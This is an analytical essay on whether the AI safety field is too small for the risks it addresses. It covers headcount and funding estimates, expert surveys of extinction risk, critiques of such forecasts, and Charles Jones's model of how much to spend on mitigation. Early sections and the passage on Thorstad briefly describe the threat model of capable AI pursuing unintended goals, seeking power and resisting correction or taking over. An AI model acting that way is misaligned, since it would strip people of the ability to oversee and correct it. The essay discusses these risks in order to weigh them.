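# Whether the AI Safety Field Is Too Small for the Risks It Addresses

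## What is meant by saying the AI safety field is too small

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical research. Some researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers intend. Others work on control, which means building safeguards to prevent disaster if alignment fails. Other people work on laws, standards and treaties, or recruit, train and fund those who do AI safety work. The AI safety field consists of the people who do any of this as their main job and the organisations that employ them.

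Existential safety is the part of AI safety that addresses existential risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. It does not cover harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions or fraud with cloned voices. The central worry comes from how engineers make modern AI. They adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. They can observe what the system does in tests, but they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do with more ability and more freedom to act. If a system much more capable than people pursued something its makers never chose, people might be unable to correct it. Some in the field worry at least as much about a small group using obedient AI to seize power.

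The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* (2026) that "far too few people" work on these risks. Many researchers and funders agree, but the phrase doesn't specify how many people would be enough. After Hilton (2023) estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that about 400 people were working on the problem, a reader replied that it was unclear whether 80,000 Hours, which published the estimate, wanted 500 or 500,000.

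### How many people and how much money

80,000 Hours now puts the number of people researching alignment and control at around 1,000, based on a count in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed the organisations he could find, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and guessed how many full-time equivalents (FTE) each employed, where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount of part-time work. He counted about 600 FTE in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total, as of September 2025. The number for alignment and control research is therefore nearer 600, since the rest includes campaigners at Pause AI and officials at the European AI Office.

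McAleese's fitted growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the others, would bring the total to roughly 1,400 by autumn 2026. The total may well be higher. One reader noticed that his figures for past years keep rising as he finds groups he had missed, and inferred that the true technical number is one and a half to two times what he reports. As McAleese replied, part of that rise comes instead from the newer version counting each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding. A range of 1,400 to 2,100 for late 2026 allows for both views, though both ends are uncertain.

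The counts differ mostly because people disagree about whom to include. Hilton gave a 90% range of 200 to 1,000, counting only time spent on existential risk and leaving out anyone still in training. Even within those limits, his counts from staff lists averaged 196 technical FTE, while a method that added relevant university research gave 580. McAleese used a broader definition that includes bodies such as the AI Now Institute, which work largely on present harms, so the rise from 400 to 1,100 is partly growth and partly a change of definition. Company staff are especially hard to count. Judging by research output, McAleese credits Anthropic with 40 technical safety people and OpenAI with 15, but concedes that many others there may do some safety work. Successful methods also stop being classed as safety work. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, papers on reinforcement learning from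 human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time researchers treated it as standard practice rather than a safety topic.

The most recent tally of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. Its rows add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 total overstates AI safety funding because it includes money for other causes. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder, is allocating to catastrophic risks of every kind, including pandemics. Another $250 million is the expected giving of the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Counting Coefficient at its 2025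 level and excluding the OpenAI Foundation leaves about $1 billion.

The forecasts also change considerably. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy's total for the year at $350 million by doubling a half-year figure; by November the *Bulletin* had cut the forecast to $200 million. Some grants appear twice, once under the original donor and once under an intermediary. The table covers only philanthropy, so it omits government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Still, on any reading of the figures, philanthropic funding has grown much faster over the past year than McAleese's headcount trend.

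### Four claims behind one phrase

One thing people mean by "too small" is that a well-run society would choose a bigger field, adding to it until the last dollar bought only a dollar's worth of protection. There are ordinary economic reasons to expect a shortfall. A company that builds a dangerous system bears only a fraction of the harm it causes, and future generations, as 80,000 Hours points out, cannot vote or buy anything. If the chance of disaster is anywhere near the 5% that surveyed AI researchers typically gave, on the order of a billion dollars a year looks low for the whole world. This claim is about the right total, so it doesn't depend on how much other fields receive.

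A different claim is that the field is smaller than others that took on problems of similar difficulty. McAleese made this comparison in reply to a reader, using figures he had ChatGPT look up: about 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project, 3,000 on site at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. By that standard the field is short by a factor of two or three, perhaps less. But alignment researchers have no agreed test for when their work is finished, while the genome and vaccine teams knew what a finished job would look like. Another reader objected that a field that is too small would be much worse than one that is too large, which is a fair argument about what society should choose.

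A third version, which newspapers tend to prefer, compares the field with AI development itself. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called investment in safety roles something like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes the share of company research that should go to safety as one of the most important questions of our time, and takes the view that it should be very high. Growth rates give the complaint some support. A commenter on McAleese's count estimated that capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able, grows by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety.

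The ratio of AI development to safety research depends heavily on whether one counts people or money. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on frontier AI. Given McAleese's figure of 600 technical safety researchers, that is at least one for every seventeen frontier researchers. The same guide compares spending on safety with the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on AI each year, a gap of several hundred to one, largely because AI companies spend so much on chips. A lopsided ratio also doesn't show whether to expand safety research or slow AI development. Someone who thinks safety research cannot keep pace might want slower development and have no particular view on how many safety researchers there should be.

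For people deciding where to donate or work, the most important claim is that the field is so small that the next dollar or person does unusual good. 80,000 Hours says this outright, telling readers that by changing career path they could be among the first 10,000 people working on the problem. It also says that work on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as valuable as work on the best global health programmes, which are already far better than most charity. It reasons that the stakes are existential, while AI risks receive under 1% of what global health does.

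The AI safety field can be smaller than a well-run society would choose even if a particular donor's next dollar should go elsewhere. Suppose that more spending on AI safety would prevent one expected death for every $300,000. According to 80,000 Hours, Britain's health service and many US agencies will pay over $1 million to save a life. A government that applied this standard consistently would therefore fund much more AI safety work. But a donor who can save a child's life for $3,000 through a malaria charity should still choose the charity, because AI safety would cost her 100 times as much per death prevented.

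Timing can also make one of the two claims true and the other false. A society might regret not having trained 5,000 safety researchers over the past decade, yet a donor who offered the money for them today would find too few people ready to hire. It is safer to infer what society should do from the value of the next dollar. If that dollar does far more good in AI safety than almost anywhere else, a society that cares about the same outcomes should spend more on it.

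### Average value and marginal value

The average value of a field's work is the good it has done so far, divided by the people or dollars it took. The marginal value is the good that one more person or dollar would add. Arguments about the size of the field go wrong most often by confusing the two, because a field's record shows its average value, while a decision to join or fund it depends on the marginal value.

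Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have together cut the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million lives saved, or an average of 80,000 per worker. One more worker might add more or less than that average.

| How total benefit grows with headcount | Average per worker | Added by the next worker |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 80,000 lives | 80,000 lives |
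| With the square root (four times the people do twice the good) | 80,000 lives | about 40,000 lives |
| With the logarithm (each doubling adds about the same amount) | 80,000 lives | about 11,600 lives |

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before, as happens here under the square root and the logarithm. Marginal value can also exceed the average. For example, a field with money and eager junior staff but nobody to lead them may gain more from one experienced manager than it has gained from its typical member.

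Average funding per person is also a poor guide to the cost of adding another researcher. The $566 million that funders gave in 2025 comes to about $515,000 for each of McAleese's 1,100 FTE, but companies and governments pay many of those people, and a good part of the money went on things other than salaries. The next researcher might cost a modest stipend if a capable newcomer is waiting for a place, or several times the average if the only suitable candidate has an offer from an AI company.

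### From a risk to a funding decision

Between a belief that AI might cause a catastrophe and a decision to fund work against it lie several separate estimates:

1. How likely the catastrophe is, and how much it would destroy.
2. How much a society should pay to make it less likely by a given amount.
3. How much less likely another year of work would make it, given the work already under way.
4. How much such work another dollar buys, which depends on whether there are people to hire, mentors to train them and computers for their experiments.
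5. What else the funder could do with the dollar.

A donor who compares charities by lives saved can leave out the price that society puts on safety. What remains is a product:

*value of the next dollar = loss if catastrophe happens × fall in its probability per unit of extra work × units of extra work per dollar*

This example assumes that extinction would kill 8 billion people and that $500,000 buys one more year of a researcher's work. If that year lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at about $63 each, which is far less than any malaria charity spends to save a life. If it lowers the probability by one in a billion, it saves eight lives, at $62,500 each, or about twenty times the malaria charity's cost. The two break even at roughly one in 48 million, where each life costs $3,000 to save. No experiment can measure a change in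 risk that small, so two donors who agree on the probability of catastrophe and the cost of a researcher can still reach opposite decisions. Counting the generations that extinction would prevent lowers the cost per life in both cases, by a factor that depends on how many people one expects there to be and how much weight one gives them.

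## How likely experts say catastrophe is, and how far those numbers can be trusted

Thousands of people have estimated how likely an AI catastrophe is, and their answers range from well under 1% to above 50%. Much of the spread comes from who is answering and what they count as a catastrophe.

### Who has estimated the risk

Headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%)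 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Each respondent also received one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% for AI advances in general, both with no time limit and within the next 100 years, and 10% for people failing to control advanced AI. The loss-of-control figure should not be higher than the general one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But randomly assigned groups answered the different versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups. In the general version, 47% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control version, which was just enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

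AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran another wave in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as coming "soon".

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people spend four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds.

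The Forecasting Research Institute then brought sceptics and worried forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups ended the project still about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions they had found to narrow that gap by only about one point. The groups were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. So they disagree partly about when the harm would come, and someone who expects it in several centuries has much less reason to want thousands of safety researchers now.

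Superforecasters have the better general record, but they seem to have underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a page with a machine-written summary, superforecasters in a tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. This matters for their risk estimates because forecasters expect faster progress to bring more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a panel surveyed in May and June, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow. The median estimate was 10% if progress is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

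Combining those two numbers into one requires the odds of slow and rapid progress, and people have argued over what odds the panel gives. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, objected that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported the experts' answers on this question. The direction of change is clearer, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

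People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%. One attendee put extinction below 10% and disempowerment well above that. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. These people know the subject well, but many took up the work because they already thought the risk was high, so their estimates are better evidence of what the field believes than of how large the danger is.

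### Who answers, and how the question is put

Self-selection is obvious at a summit on existential risk but harder to detect in the AI Impacts survey, where about 85% of the people invited did not take part. The organisers paid respondents and didn't mention risk in the invitation, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts also looked separately at people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so strongly worried respondents can't be the reason the overall median is that high.

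A cruder check is to assume that everyone who was invited but did not respond would have put the risk at zero. The mean then falls from 9% among respondents to about 1.3% across everyone invited. That assumption is surely too extreme, yet most people would still refuse to take a 1.3% risk with their own lives.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. His objection to the assumption is fair for the question on good and bad outcomes, but weaker for the three extinction questions, which were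 directly about future AI advances and produced medians at least as high. His doubt about the analysis is a stronger objection to the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the survey and regretted it, similarly complained that nobody had told respondents how extinction was supposed to happen.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, and noted that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers, but nobody knows how the ethics researchers would have answered.

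The wording of a question can change forecasts far more than the gap between 5% and 10% suggests. The AI Impacts respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. In the 2022 tournament project, researchers asked members of the public about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's.

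If AI researchers' answers could shift that much, 5% would mean almost nothing. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* lists a plausible cause, probability compression, the habit of pulling very small and very large probabilities towards the middle. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. It also says it knows of only one experiment with so large an effect. These points make a millionfold error among researchers unlikely, though they don't rule out a smaller one. Nobody appears to have tried the lightning examples on researchers, though the experiment would cost little.

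### Whether anyone can estimate such a risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think better surveys would not help. Their 2024 paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no reference class of similar past events. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technology and governments. Forecasters are left with their own judgement. In the tournament, the top quarter of AI specialists said 12% or more, while the bottom quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

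A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Because such events almost never happen, telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule can also impose an infinite penalty on forecasters who give a probability of zero and turn out to be wrong, so a prudent forecaster who is unsure will err toward higher estimates.

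This shows that a large overestimate could go unnoticed, not that there is one. Breaking the risk into steps doesn't avoid the problem either, since each step needs its own guess. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gave the steps ranges instead of single values and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6%, with the true risk more likely than not below 3%. A donor who multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the number of lives at stake needs the average over the whole range of possible risks, and a few high-risk possibilities can pull that average well above the typical case.

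Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who decline to give a number still act on one, because calling a risk negligible or not urgent is itself a vague forecast. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that governments already have to judge the danger of nuclear escalation with only one wartime use of the bomb as precedent. She also notes that the platform's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the invasion, while commentators contradicted one another. This is good evidence for forecasting unusual events over a few months, but weaker evidence for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because relevant news arrives slowly and no one would be alive to score a correct prediction.

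Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which would place optimism at around 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on their essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

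Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title may suggest. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess doesn't qualify. Donors don't limit anyone's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their essay therefore leaves a foundation free to use its best guess, as long as it treats it as a guess.

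### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes both the reasons for expecting a catastrophe and the value of preventing one. One common reason for expecting a catastrophe is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems with very different goals would all seek it and might take it from humanity. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of this mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the theorems don't prove enough to support this argument. More power would also help a toddler get what it wants, but it doesn't follow that the toddler will try to overthrow anyone. Anyone persuaded by this should lower their probability of an AI takeover, but the objection doesn't establish by how much. It also doesn't address the worry that people will use obedient AI to seize power.

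His other papers concern what survival is worth. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common calculations inflate the value of reducing risk because they ignore the other dangers humanity will go on facing. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, adds that a pessimist about risk should usually value a cut in it less. A simple model shows why. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in every century. Surviving the present century then secures, on average, 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, so:

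*value of cutting this century's risk by d = d × v / r*

Preventing one catastrophe achieves less when another is likely to follow. If the risk of catastrophe per century, *r*, is 20%, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, compared with a thousand centuries if *r* is 0.1%.

One can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk will later fall close to zero. Thorstad considers that assumption questionable, but one needn't be sure of it for it to matter. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give a very high or a very low probability to humans lasting a billion years. If there is a 1% chance that the risk settles at one in a million per century, that chance alone adds roughly 10,000 centuries to the expected value of surviving this one,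 compared with five in the pessimistic case. The outcome therefore depends on how much weight one gives to small chances of an enormous future. The dispute doesn't affect a donor who counts only the people who would die in the catastrophe.

### How low the probability would have to be

Suppose such a donor expects an extra $1 billion, roughly a year of current philanthropic funding, to remove 1% of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 5%, the money lowers it by 0.05 percentage points and saves an expected 4 million lives, at $250 each. If the risk is about 0.4%, the cost per life rises to $3,000, the same as the malaria charity's.

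| Estimate | Chance | Expected deaths | Cost per life if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Share of the risk $1 billion must remove to match the malaria charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 2 billion | $50 | 0.02% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 400 million | $250 | 0.08% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | 240 million | $420 | 0.14% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.38% | 30 million | $3,300 | 1.1% |
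| Narayanan and Kapoor's threshold for optimism | 0.015% | 1.2 million | $83,000 | 28% |

The first two rows count disempowerment as if it killed everyone. If it killed half of humanity on average, as some in the field guess, the cost per life would double, but both figures would still be far below $3,000. The 2026 expert panel's estimates put the cost above $3,000 if AI progress is slow ($6,250 per life) and below it if progress is rapid ($1,250), counting only the minimum number of deaths in the panel's definition of catastrophe.

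Selection bias alone can't lower the AI researchers' figure enough to defeat the case for donating. Even the harsh assumption about people who did not reply leaves a risk of 1.3% and a cost below $1,000 per life. Ordinary differences in wording change the answer by a factor of two, which isn't enough either. Using the superforecasters' estimate instead of the AI specialists' brings the donor almost exactly to the break-even point. A millionfold error, like those in the lightning examples, would defeat the case. It would turn 5% into one in 20 million, and spending $1 billion to remove the entire risk would then save only 400 lives in expectation.

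The lack of a reference class is no reason to raise or lower the risk estimate. To reach the break-even point, a donor has to be fairly confident that the risk is low. A donor who thinks there is a one-in-twelve chance that the risk is 5%, and that it is otherwise zero, already has an average estimate of about 0.4%. Lashkari mentions ambiguity aversion, a rule under which people who don't trust any single probability choose the action that does best under the worst plausible one. A donor who followed this rule would treat doubt about the estimates as a reason to spend more.

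Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such reasoning can end up like Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize justifies acting on any probability, however small. It doesn't go that far if donors count only the 8 billion people alive today. At a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, spending $1 billion to remove all of the risk would save an expected 8,000 lives at $125,000 each, and the malaria charity would save far more lives for the same money. The warning does apply to donors who also count all future generations. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people, and almost no probability is small enough to offset a number that large.

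The assumption that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk is also a guess, and nobody has surveyed thousands of researchers about it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that the probability of doom doesn't measure what a policy would change. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so the risk without extra safety work is unclear. If $1 billion removes only 0.01% of the risk, the cost at a 5% chance of extinction is $25,000 per life, and a donor who fully trusts the AI researchers should still choose malaria charities.

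A government willing to pay $1 million to save a life would break even at an extinction risk of about 0.001%, again assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Even a risk of 0.015% is about twelve times the break-even level.

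## How much spending a given risk would justify

A society can conclude that an extra billion dollars is worth spending without knowing how many billions to spend in total. To find the point where another dollar stops being worth it, the society needs to decide how much it would pay for a given gain in safety and estimate how much safety each additional dollar buys.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

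People regularly trade small risks of death for money. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to measure this trade. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by, say, 1 in 10,000. They can also look at what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If each person would pay $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 reduction, then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death among them. That sum is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

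Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this price to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. That exceeds a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, because avoiding the risk protects all of a person's remaining years. If the danger arrives within two decades, spending that amount would take roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a Covid-19 mortality risk of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

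The $100,000 is what a person would pay to eliminate the risk entirely. In the slides for a later talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the 5% figure incomplete because it ignores how well the spending works. A second problem is that agencies derive the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size can't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Jones built a model to deal with both problems.

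### The choice between consumption and mitigation

The model has one representative person, who stands for everyone. She has an income *y* for a period of about ten years and divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, meaning anything that lowers the risk from AI. At the end of the period AI either kills everybody, with probability *δ*(*x*), or does not, and life continues. She chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

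*u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption now, *V* is the value of the rest of her life after the danger has passed, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. Moving a dollar from consumption to mitigation costs her a little satisfaction today and slightly raises her chance of having a future. She should keep moving dollars until the loss equals the gain. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, the condition becomes:

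*s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life*

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. For a first estimate, Jones used an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The product of all three numbers is 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of her income on mitigation.

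The elasticity of 0.01 is only a plausible guess, and it should change as spending grows. The full model replaces it with a curve:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e<sup>−αx</sup>*

Three inputs determine the curve, and none comes from data on AI safety work. The first is *δ₀*, the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones set at 1%. The second is *φ*, the share of that risk that spending can remove, which he set at one half. The third is the effectiveness of spending, which determines *α*. Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Spending one year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount lowers it below 0.5%.

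The remaining settings are more conventional. In ten years, someone who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40, so the value of her life falls from 180 years of consumption to 135, and discounting at 1% a year lowers it to about 120. Each additional dollar she gives up hurts more than the last. After she gives up 16% of her consumption, losing another dollar reduces her satisfaction by about 40% more than losing the first one did. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

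### The results of the March 2025 version

With these inputs, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the share falls to 8.3%, and if it is 2%, the share rises to 23.2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share falls to 5.9%. Giving some weight to future people, equal in number to the present population, raises the share to 29.5%.

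The recommended budget is largest when spending on mitigation is moderately effective. If a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2%. If it would eliminate 50%, the best share rises to 15.8%, but at 80% it falls to 12.5%, because more effective spending removes more of the risk for less money.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

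The zeros come from the shape of the curve. The first dollar removes more risk than any later one, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. Jones's approximate test for spending nothing is:

*effectiveness × years in the period × value of the removable risk < 1*

At baseline, the removable risk is half a percentage point. If life is worth 120 years of consumption, removing that risk is worth 0.6 years of income. The test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the spending were five times less effective, the test would give 0.6, and the person should spend nothing. The person should also spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1%.

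### One year's income or ten

A simple comparison of costs and benefits casts doubt on the 15.8% figure. Spending that share of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. Removing all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' income, and the plan removes just two thirds of it, so the plan costs much more than it is worth.

Jones's formula mixes two units of income. He sets income for the whole ten-year period equal to 1, and in a footnote he counts one year's GDP as a tenth of a unit when working out how effective spending is. But he enters the value of life as about 120, which is measured in single years of income. In units of ten years' income, the same life is worth 12, so entering 120 overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the money that protects it.

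Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 use the same calibration and show the same results. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth about 0.3 years' income, less than the full year's income it costs.

Measuring everything in single years of income corrects the formula. The first dollars spent are somewhat more effective than the average dollar in a full year's GDP, with a rate of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) instead of 0.5. Multiplying this rate by 0.6 gives 0.42. Because the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, the best share to spend at baseline is zero.

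| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly share, March 2025 formula | Best yearly share, all amounts in single years' income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

After the correction, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same share of GDP. Spending is justified only above a risk of about 2.4%. Of the twelve cases Jones tabulated, only the one that counts future people still justifies spending, at about 5% of GDP. When the simulations use his ranges, roughly 85% of runs now give zero spending, up from a third. If the initial risk can go as high as 10%, about half of the runs give zero.

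The model also treats consumption and GDP as equal, a smaller simplification that has an effect in the same direction. American consumption is only about two thirds of GDP. Measuring the value of life in years of GDP per person raises the threshold from 2.4% to about 3.6% and lowers the best share at a 5% risk from 8.3% to just under 4%.

The main results have not changed since. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) repeated the average of just over 8% and put 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion.

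Much of the argument still holds, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than the baseline assumes. At a 5% risk, the median in the survey of AI researchers, spending several percent of GDP would still be justified. Jones's guess about effectiveness is also very pessimistic in dollar terms, since it implies that spending $31 trillion would remove only a quarter of the risk. If a tenth of that sum achieved the same reduction, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk.

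The 1.8% from the rough calculation must also be divided by ten, which gives 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. This result stays above zero because the calculation assumes an elasticity of 0.01 whatever people now spend, whereas on the exponential curve the elasticity shrinks towards zero as spending does.

In May 2026 Jones said that a smaller sum, $100 billion a year (a third of 1% of US GDP), is easy to justify. That is $1 trillion over a decade. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each before the model's adjustments for time, the spending would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is 4% of a 1% risk but less than 1% of a 5% risk. Jones's own guess about effectiveness is that $1 trillion would remove 1.1% of the risk, whatever its size. The spending is therefore justified if the risk is near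 the surveyed researchers' 5%, but not at his baseline of 1%.

### What the money would buy

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper, questioned whether "mitigation" is something a society can simply buy. The deaths from Covid-19 and the costs of preventing them were well defined, but he found it much less clear what the investment would consist of for AI. He also listed catastrophes that might kill no one, such as a few people gaining lasting control of the economy and government. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure such harms, so a model built on it leaves out part of what the AI safety field is trying to prevent.

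He also raised ambiguity aversion, a rule under which doubt about the risk is a reason to spend more. But the effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain as the risk, and someone equally cautious about effectiveness would assume that the money achieves nothing and not spend it. The rule therefore gives an answer only after someone decides which uncertainty to be cautious about.

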